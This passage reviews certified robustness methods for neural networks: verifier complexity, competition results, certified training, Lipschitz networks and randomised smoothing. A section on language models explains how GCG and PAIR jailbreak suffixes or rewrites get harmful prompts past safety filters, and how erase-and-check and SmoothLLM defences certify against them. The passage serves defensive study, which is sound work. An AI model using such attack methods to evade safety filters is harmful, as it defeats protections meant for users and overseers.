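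Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that none will. Katz and colleagues showed in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A ReLU network can encode a type of logic puzzle known to be hard. Each clause of the puzzle is a condition such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. With true as 1 and false as 0, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. One output of the network is 1 minus the sum of such terms over all the clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A second output is the sum of xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all the variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can always determine whether some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most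 0 can therefore solve every such puzzle. If it were always fast, it would give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind. The organisers know which half of the puzzles have a solution, so they can check the verifiers' answers.

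Another benchmark, Relusplitter, shows the effect of unstable ReLUs directly. It rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. The toy network can illustrate this. Because x + 1 = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the network is equivalent to

y = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x),

in which all three units are unstable. Suppose that a verifier bounds each unit separately and does not notice that two of them cancel. With the lower line of slope 1 that worked before, the bound is now y ≥ 1/3 + (2/3)x, which falls to 0 at x = −0.5, so the proof fails. With a slope of 1/3, the bound is y ≥ 1/3 everywhere, and the proof succeeds. Adjusting the slopes can thus save a proof without any splitting, although the bound is still worse than the 0.5 for the original network.

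### Training a network so that a verifier can certify it

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores too low. For robustness, the relevant loss is the largest one in the perturbation set, but computing it exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead minimises an underestimate of this loss found by an attack, while certified training, in its original form, minimises an overestimate computed from a verifier's bounds.

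Suppose that y in the toy network is a margin and the loss is log(1 + e^(−y)). The true worst case, y = 0.5, gives a loss of 0.47, while the interval bound of −0.5 gives 0.97. To see what minimising the second number does, let the network be

y = ReLU(x + 1) − w·ReLU(x),

with w = 1 at the start. The interval lower bound is 0.5 − w. If training reduces w to 0.4, the bound rises to 0.1, and simple intervals now prove that y > 0. But the function has changed too. At x = 1 the output is now 1.6 instead of 1, and if the data called for 1, the network fits them less well. On a larger scale, this is why certified training costs accuracy.

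One might expect tighter bounds to train better networks, but in early methods the loosest ones, plain intervals, worked best. De Palma attributes this to the smoother and more continuous loss that they produce. More recent methods blend the two estimates. One of them, CC-IBP, computes the loss on the margin

(1 − λ) × (margin under attack) + λ × (interval lower bound).

For the original toy network, this margin is 0.5 − λ if the attack finds the worst case. On CIFAR-10, De Palma uses λ = 0.01 for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and λ = 0.5 for 8/255, so the bound needs far more weight at the larger radius. After training, branch and bound certifies the network, because it can prove properties that interval bounds cannot.

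De Palma also adds a term that pulls the network's internal features towards those of an adversarially trained network, an idea close to that of Melis and colleagues. Over six training runs at radius 2/255, this raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. Engineers who know L for a network can compute a certified safe radius from a single run of it, without using a verifier.

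At the middle of the toy network's input interval, x = 0.25, the output is 1. The steepest slope of y is 1, so L = 1 and y stays positive for any change in x smaller than 1. Since the interval extends only 0.75 to each side, this proves the property.

For a classifier with L measured in the ℓ2 norm, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the formula

certified radius = margin / (√2 × L),

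where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. The √2 is there because one score can fall while the other rises, so the gap between them can change by up to √2 times the distance that the scores move as a group. With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.42.

Finding a good L is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but often one that is much too large. In the toy network, the step from x to the pair (x + 1, x) stretches distances by a factor of √2, ReLU does not stretch them, and the final subtraction stretches them by √2 again. The product is 2, twice the true constant, so the radius at x = 0.25 is only 0.5, which is too small to cover the interval. In a deep network trained in the ordinary way, the overestimate grows with each layer and can make the radius too small to be useful.

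Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, are a common choice for the weights. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain them. The first adds a penalty to the loss, which pushes the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second uses a formula to turn unconstrained parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. The third uses a training algorithm in which each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

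Such a network also needs training for large margins, or its certificates will be correct but cover only a tiny radius. One method subtracts √2 × L × ε from the score of the correct class before computing the loss, so the loss is low only when the margin is wide enough to certify radius ε. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. A large margin is therefore evidence of robustness only if L is known and small.

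The approach does not yet work well for transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weights it applies to the input also depend on the input. Researchers have designed replacements for this layer, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What the user has to supply

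To run a verifier, the user needs the network's architecture, its trained weights, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. A customer who can reach a model only through a provider's website therefore cannot produce a certificate of this kind, but can still run ordinary tests that treat the network as a black box.

In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, one file in the ONNX format holds the network's architecture and weights. The verifier must support every operation in the file. One 2026 entrant, Bright, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Any processing between the sensor and the network, such as rescaling the pixels, must be included in either the file or the input set, or the proof will be about a different system. Retraining changes the weights, so it requires a new proof.

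A second file, in a language called VNN-LIB, describes the input set and the outputs that would violate the property. For the toy network, the file would contain the constraints −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 0. The result "unsat" means that no x satisfies them and the property holds, while "sat" comes with a counterexample. A new version of the language, released in 2026, can also express properties that involve several runs of a network, such as the requirement that a larger input never produce a smaller output.

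If time runs out, the verifier returns neither answer. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the time limit and the network, and an assessor should record both.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. Each benchmark is a collection of instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit. The table gives results on the 3,373 instances of the regular track for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant.

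| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Total solved | Share solved | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

SuperSimple runs a standard attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so branch and bound matters mainly for proving. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of branch and bound for proofs, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the second-place verifier, in two months with an AI coding tool that mostly ran Claude Opus 4.8.

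Entrants lost 150 points for an incorrect result and earned 10 for a correct one, so one error cancelled 15 correct results. Not every entrant was a sound verifier. SobolBox, for instance, searches for the extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the ones it finds satisfy that property, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

Benchmark designers set the time limits and choose instances that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often a verifier will succeed on a new system. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its instances allow a change to only one pixel. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances, with 100 seconds for each. The vision transformers in the competition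 had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

The language benchmark, safeNLP, is smaller still. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies those numbers, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that the network assigns the right class to every point in the box. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model in front of it, so a new rewording is protected only if its 30 numbers fall inside the box.

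### The cost in accuracy and computing time

De Palma compared networks produced by certified training with the adversarially trained networks that served as their teachers. Both use the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, apart from small changes for ImageNet. All radii are in the ℓ∞ norm, and the ImageNet images are reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Data and radius | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy, first 500 pictures |
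|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

Networks from certified training are about 7 points less accurate than those from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, 23 points less accurate at 8/255, and 12 points less accurate on ImageNet. The gap from ordinary training is larger, because ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures right.

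The last column covers only 500 pictures because verifying the adversarially trained networks takes so long. On the full test sets, the certified networks scored 64.60% and 35.52% on CIFAR-10 at radii 2/255 and 8/255, and 13.96% on ImageNet at 1/255. The ImageNet score is two and a half times the score on the first 500 pictures. That gap is far too large to be chance, so those 500 are evidently harder than average. The column can still be used to compare two networks fairly, since both are tested on the same pictures, but it is a poor estimate of either network's overall score.

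Progress has been uneven. On ImageNet at radius 1/255, an early network trained on interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 6.13%, less than half of today's 13.96%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained on interval bounds had already reached 34.97% in 2021. ReLU networks have gained only about half a point since then, although their accuracy on unaltered pictures has risen from 48.94% to 55.13%. SortNet, a network with a limited Lipschitz constant, has a higher certified accuracy at this radius, 40.39%, and an accuracy of 54.84% on unaltered pictures. All of De Palma's own figures are probably slightly optimistic, because he tuned the settings on the same pictures he used for the final evaluation, as is usual in this field.

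Verification can also take longer than training. On one graphics processor, De Palma's CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255 took about 4.5 hours to train, not counting the time to train its teacher network, and an estimated 30 hours to verify on 10,000 pictures, with at most 10 minutes for each. Verifying the ImageNet network on 50,000 pictures would take about two weeks. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant needs only one run per picture to certify its predictions, which is its main practical advantage.

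Time limits can even make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for a narrower and a wider CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the pictures, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.33%, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network's unfinished pictures alone took almost 400 hours of computing.

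## Computing a certificate from many altered copies of an input

A verifier that bounds a network layer by layer needs the network's weights and scales poorly to large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the network's outputs. A program adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the network classify each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the input can alter the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the formula that most later work uses.

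### From a majority to a radius

Let f be the original classifier. The noise adds to each coordinate of the input x an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x. Suppose that this class has probability p, which is more than one half. Then g returns the same class for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

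R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, a class that wins 84% of all possible noisy copies has a certified radius of σ.

To see why the formula holds, suppose that an attacker moves the input x by a distance r. The noisy copies are now centred on a new point, and fewer of them may fall in the region that f assigns to the original class. We know only that this region contains a share p of the copies around x, so we need to find which such region would lose the most copies.

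One can build this region by adding points in order, starting with those whose likelihood as copies of x is highest relative to their likelihood as copies of the moved input. These points lie farthest in the direction opposite to the attacker's move. Adding points until the region holds a share p of the copies of x gives it a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, so the classifier that is easiest to change is linear.

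Along the direction of the move, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After the move, it lies only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead of the new centre, and the original class keeps a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This share exceeds one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so the radius is valid for all of them. For example, with p = 0.84 and σ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 from x. A move of 0.3 leaves the original class with at least 66% of the votes, while a move of 0.5 could reduce it to 50%.

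No formula can guarantee a larger radius without more information about f, because the linear classifier's answer changes just beyond R. For a deep network, the true radius may be larger. Cohen and colleagues also connect R to Lipschitz constants. As the input moves, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so R is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Smoothing provides this constant for any architecture, including transformers.

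The certificate applies to g, not f. An operator who certifies the vote but then runs the network only once per input to save time has no guarantee. Building g requires only queries to f, so a customer can certify a smoothed version of a provider's closed model.

### How many copies a radius needs

A program cannot compute p exactly for a neural network, so it estimates p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then draw 100,000 new copies, count how many f assigns to that class, and compute the binomial lower bound on p. They need the new sample because the class that leads in a small sample tends to be overrepresented in it.

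Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and the permitted error probability α is 0.001. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and R = 0.5 × 3.81 = 1.91. If 99% agree, the bound is about 0.989 and R is about 1.15, which is 40% smaller.

With these settings, the largest possible certified radius is 1.91, which a picture gets when the vote is unanimous. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would also get 1.91, even though its true radius is infinite. At a fixed noise level, only a larger sample can raise this limit, and it does so slowly.

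| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

When plotted against radius, certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at this limit. The sample size causes the drop, so it is not evidence that the classifier suddenly becomes fragile there.

More noise also raises the limit, but then f has to recognise noisier pictures. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on only 44% of unaltered pictures but had a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose σ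 for each picture. The certificate is valid only where that choice stays the same, so its radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their error probabilities add up. The second model increases the computing time for a prediction by about 60%. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report gains of 9% to 17% over earlier methods at radii from 0.5 to 1.5.

The error probability α applies to each input separately, so with α = 0.001, a run over 50,000 pictures could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics processor and certified only 500 pictures. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

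Prediction without a radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The program abstains if the vote is too close. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force an abstention by making the vote close, even inside the certified radius. The certificate rules out a different answer, but the program may still abstain, so the surrounding system needs a safe response when it does.

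### What the radius means for each pixel

A radius of 1.91 covers only a small change to each pixel when the change is spread across a whole picture. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes each of them by t, the ℓ2 size of the change is t × √150,528, or about 388t. The certificate therefore covers such a change only up to t = 0.0049, or 1.25/255, which is barely more than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, the same radius would allow 8.8/255.

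The same radius allows a larger change to each number if the attacker changes fewer of them. A radius of 1.91 covers changing any 100 numbers in the input by up to 0.19 (about 49/255) each, or switching any three from 0 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues argue that high resolution need not weaken the guarantee, because larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise. Suppose a program averages each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture to get a 56 × 56 one. Averaging 16 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by 4, so the large picture can carry four times as much noise as the small one, and its certified radius is four times as large. The square root of the number of input values, √150,528 for the large picture, is also four times as large, so the limit per pixel is the same for both. This works only if the small picture still shows what the object is. The highest noise level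 Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet is σ = 1.

### Removing the noise before classifying

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier. The proof holds for any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the model expects a picture multiplied by √a plus noise with standard deviation √(1 − a), where a depends on the step. Multiplying the noisy copy by √a produces the right mixture if

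σ² = (1 − a)/a.

For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, a is 0.8. Carlini and colleagues find the matching step, then run the model once to estimate the clean picture. Standard classifiers were more accurate on these estimates than on pictures denoised over many steps, perhaps because each further step adds a little noise and destroys information. The diffusion model's pixels run from −1 to 1, so the radius must be halved before comparing it with results for pixels from 0 to 1.

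In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved the classifier that follows the denoiser. A diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly, so its output differs somewhat from the clean images the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that makes these errors especially harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii, using the best noise level for each radius.

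| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Copies per picture | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 10,000 | 100 |

The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 pictures, so the 95% confidence interval for the 74% is about 64% to 82%. A radius of 3 is also hard to certify because, with σ = 1 and 10,000 copies, at most three copies can disagree.

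These figures are much higher than those for deterministic verification. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% of pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which on a full-size picture covers changes of up to 0.99/255 in every pixel value at once. De Palma's deterministic certificates covered 13.96% of reduced ImageNet pictures at 1/255. The two results are not directly comparable, because the smoothed system uses pretrained networks too large for current deterministic verifiers, and its guarantee is only probabilistic.

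Each of the 10,000 copies must pass through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters before it reaches the classifier. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds with batches of 32. If that is the time for a whole batch, certifying one picture takes about eight minutes. Denoising in many steps takes longer. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, measured 52 minutes per picture for one such method, DensePure. They trained one network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier in a single pass. They report certified accuracy 5.3% above that of Carlini and colleagues on average, with about 1/85 of the computation.

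Other papers try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* explores whether a trained estimator can predict the radius without many runs of the classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network near the input, which makes certification almost ten times faster. It reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. If the network is far from linear across the range of the noise, the calculated p may be too high and the radius too large. Because the reported gain is so large, an assessor should check whether the proof accounts for the approximation error and repeat some of the certificates with ordinary sampling.

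### Deleting tokens from a prompt

Normally distributed noise makes sense for pixels but not for words, so Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) delete parts of the text instead in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. They consider a safety filter, a model that labels each prompt as harmful or safe before a language model answers it. Attackers can add tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful prompt so that the filter labels it as safe. One attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), automatically searches for a string of such tokens, which often looks like gibberish.

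Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure flags the prompt. The guarantee has a two-line proof:

Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let S be any suffix of k tokens, where k ≤ d. Deleting the last k tokens of P + S leaves P, which the filter flags, so erase-and-check flags P + S.

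The proof works for every suffix, so nobody has to search through the roughly 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens that a 32,000-token vocabulary allows. The certified detection rate is the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter catches. It was 92% on 520 prompts for the language model Llama 2, and 100% on 120 test prompts for DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task. If those 120 are a random sample of the harmful prompts that matter, catching all of them limits the miss rate to 2.5% with 95% confidence. Both filters are old by the standards of 2026, but the proof also applies to newer ones.

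The guarantee comes from the deletions, not from the strength of the filter. Without the deletions, GCG suffixes of only 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

Randomised smoothing needs a majority of copies to agree, whereas erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if even one version is flagged. One is enough because the guarantee only covers harmful prompts disguised as safe, and attackers have little reason to do the reverse. However, this rule can cause false alarms. For example, a harmless question about how to build a bomb shelter looks harmful without its last word. With d = 20, the procedure wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and about 2% with DistilBERT, whose training had included shortened harmless prompts. ChatGPT wrote the test prompts, so the rate could be different for real customers.

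Kumar and colleagues extend the method to tokens that an attacker inserts elsewhere in the prompt. The filter must then check every version of the prompt that could result from deleting the inserted tokens. The table gives the number of filter calls for a 100-token prompt, including the attacker's tokens.

| Additions covered | Versions to check | Filter calls |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | The whole prompt and 20 shortened ones | 21 |
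| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | Every deletion of one block of up to 20 tokens | 1,811 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens, anywhere | Every deletion of up to 6 tokens | About 1.27 billion |

The test prompts were evidently much shorter than 100 tokens. With DistilBERT, checking a prompt took 0.30 seconds on average for one block of up to 20 tokens and 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens. With Llama 2, Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens and at three scattered tokens. They also found that, in the suffix case, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. This faster method has no guarantee, because the sample may omit the version with exactly the attack removed.

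All three guarantees cover only added tokens. If an attacker rewords or translates the request, deleting tokens doesn't recover the original, so the certificate doesn't apply.

### Later certificates for language models

SmoothLLM is a defence for the language model itself. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's responses by majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal certificate. If a single altered copy defeats the attack with probability q, the chance that at least half of N copies do so is

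Σ C(N, t) qᵗ(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2, rounded up, to N.

If each altered copy independently has probability q = 0.8 of defeating the attack, a majority of 11 copies will defeat it with probability 98.8%. But q is hard to determine. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix always fails once k or more of its characters have changed, so that q is the probability of changing at least k. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds. In tests with GCG and with PAIR, an attack that rewrites prompts in natural language, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero at a threshold.

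The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. If ε is 0.1, q falls from 0.8 to 0.72 and the defence's success rate falls from 98.8% to 94.2%. But ε has to be estimated from data on known attacks, and a new attack may survive character changes more often than those do. Unlike the guarantee for erase-and-check, this one depends on which attack the defender faces. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing-based defences and a method that works with closed models. An assessor should check whether its analysis makes the same kind of assumption.

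Random ablation hides part of the input in each copy, which allows a guarantee without assumptions about how an attack works. Suppose each copy of a 100-token prompt shows only 10 randomly chosen tokens, and an attacker has replaced 5 of the 100. About 58% of the copies show none of the replaced tokens, so the attacker can influence at most about 42%. If a classifier flags more than 92% of the copies of the original prompt, it must still flag more than half after any such attack. But the classifier receives only a tenth of the prompt's tokens in each copy, which limits how often it can reach 92%.

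*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adapts ablation to chat systems. It hides parts of the user's text but leaves the chat template intact, because the application needs that fixed text to work. *AdaptDel* (2025) builds certificates from copies with random deletions, made at an adjustable rate. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines several kinds of noise to defend against attacks that mix different kinds of change.

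Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify against accidental changes such as typing errors and different prompt formats. They object that smoothing needs many runs per prompt and that its accuracy can only be as good as the model's average performance on altered prompts. Their own certificate limits how far random changes are likely to move a model's internal scores. In the simplest case, m inputs each have n coordinates, and independent random changes move each coordinate by at most c. For a score with Lipschitz constant γ, the shift stays below

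C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

for all m inputs with probability at least 1 − φ. C is the largest average shift, in either direction, that the changes cause for any of the inputs. Subtracting a constant from the score can reduce it. For example, if typing errors raise a score by between 1 and 3 on average, C is 3, but subtracting 2 brings it down to 1.

This certificate gives no protection against a deliberate attacker, who does not choose changes at random. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in classification tasks where the first generated token is the answer. Most smoothing methods for text are also limited to classification. Votes are easy to count when the output is a label, but comparing longer answers requires a failure test to decide which of them count as the same.

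## Checking what a certificate leaves uncovered

A high certified accuracy can be a poor guide to how a deployed system will behave. Changes to inputs in use may lie outside the perturbation set, a certified answer may be wrong, and the inputs in use may have no certificates. Rounding errors may also have made the reported radius too large. An assessor can check for each of these problems separately.

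### Changes outside the perturbation set

The first check is to measure how large an expected change is in the norm the certificate uses. Brightening every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture by 0.01 is barely visible, but it moves the picture by about 3.9 in the ℓ2 norm. That is about twice the radius of 1.9 that can be certified when all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. A small camera movement can produce an even larger change. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half white, shifting it sideways by one pixel can change 672 values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of about 26.

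Engineers who expect such a change can certify robustness to it directly. For brightening, they can add the same number t, between 0 and 0.01, to every pixel value and have a verifier bound the network's output over that range. Mangal and colleagues point out that researchers handle rotations similarly, by limiting the angle instead of the change in each pixel. Protection against unexpected changes depends on whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to others.

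Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured robustness to unforeseen attacks on 100 of the ImageNet classes. They trained 48 networks against eight attacks, four of them new. The new attacks add fog, snow or textured noise, or alter the picture in its compressed JPEG form. Each attack adjusts its distortion to mislead the network being tested. Light snow adjusted this way exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snow.

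Kang and colleagues score a network against an attack by adding up its accuracy at six strengths of the attack, dividing by the corresponding sum for the best networks trained against that attack, and multiplying by 100. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its designers had known about the attack. The last column of the table averages the scores for six attacks that the networks had not trained against: the four new ones, ℓ1 changes and elastic warping.

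| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against ℓ∞ attack | Mean score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ attack, up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ attack, up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ attack, up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 attack, up to 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Robustness to one kind of attack carries over only partly to others. Training against stronger ℓ∞ attacks eventually made the networks worse against everything else, so a buyer who compared only ℓ∞ scores would have chosen a network trained at 16/255 over one trained at 4/255 and got less protection against the unforeseen attacks. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice as much computing as ℓ2 training alone and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

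A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) includes models from as late as 2023. It has 19 attacks, eight of which form the main benchmark, ImageNet-UA. The score is now the average accuracy under those eight attacks at medium strength, so it cannot be compared with the earlier version's score. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a study with people to check that the altered pictures still show the same thing. The "polygons" attack in the table overlays coloured shapes on the picture.

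| Network and training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Snow | Polygons | Mean of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, against ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, against ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, against ℓ∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 30.2% | 2.5% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
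| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.2% | 46.2% | 27.7% |

The two ConvNeXt networks have similar averages but different weaknesses. The adversarially trained one does much better in snow, while the other does better against polygons but has no robustness to the ℓ∞ attack. An average therefore can't replace testing the changes that matter in a given application. (Another table in the paper gives DINOv2 27.7% under the ℓ∞ attack and a mean of 27.2%, but DINOv2's eight separate scores average 27.7%.) More varied training images can also help. On CIFAR-10, adding the augmentation method PixMix to adversarial training at 4/255 raised the mean from 37.3% to 45.1%.

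The networks in both tables had either adversarial or ordinary training, so the results are only indirect evidence about certified networks. But they show that an assessor can infer little about a network's robustness to snow from its robustness to small pixel changes.

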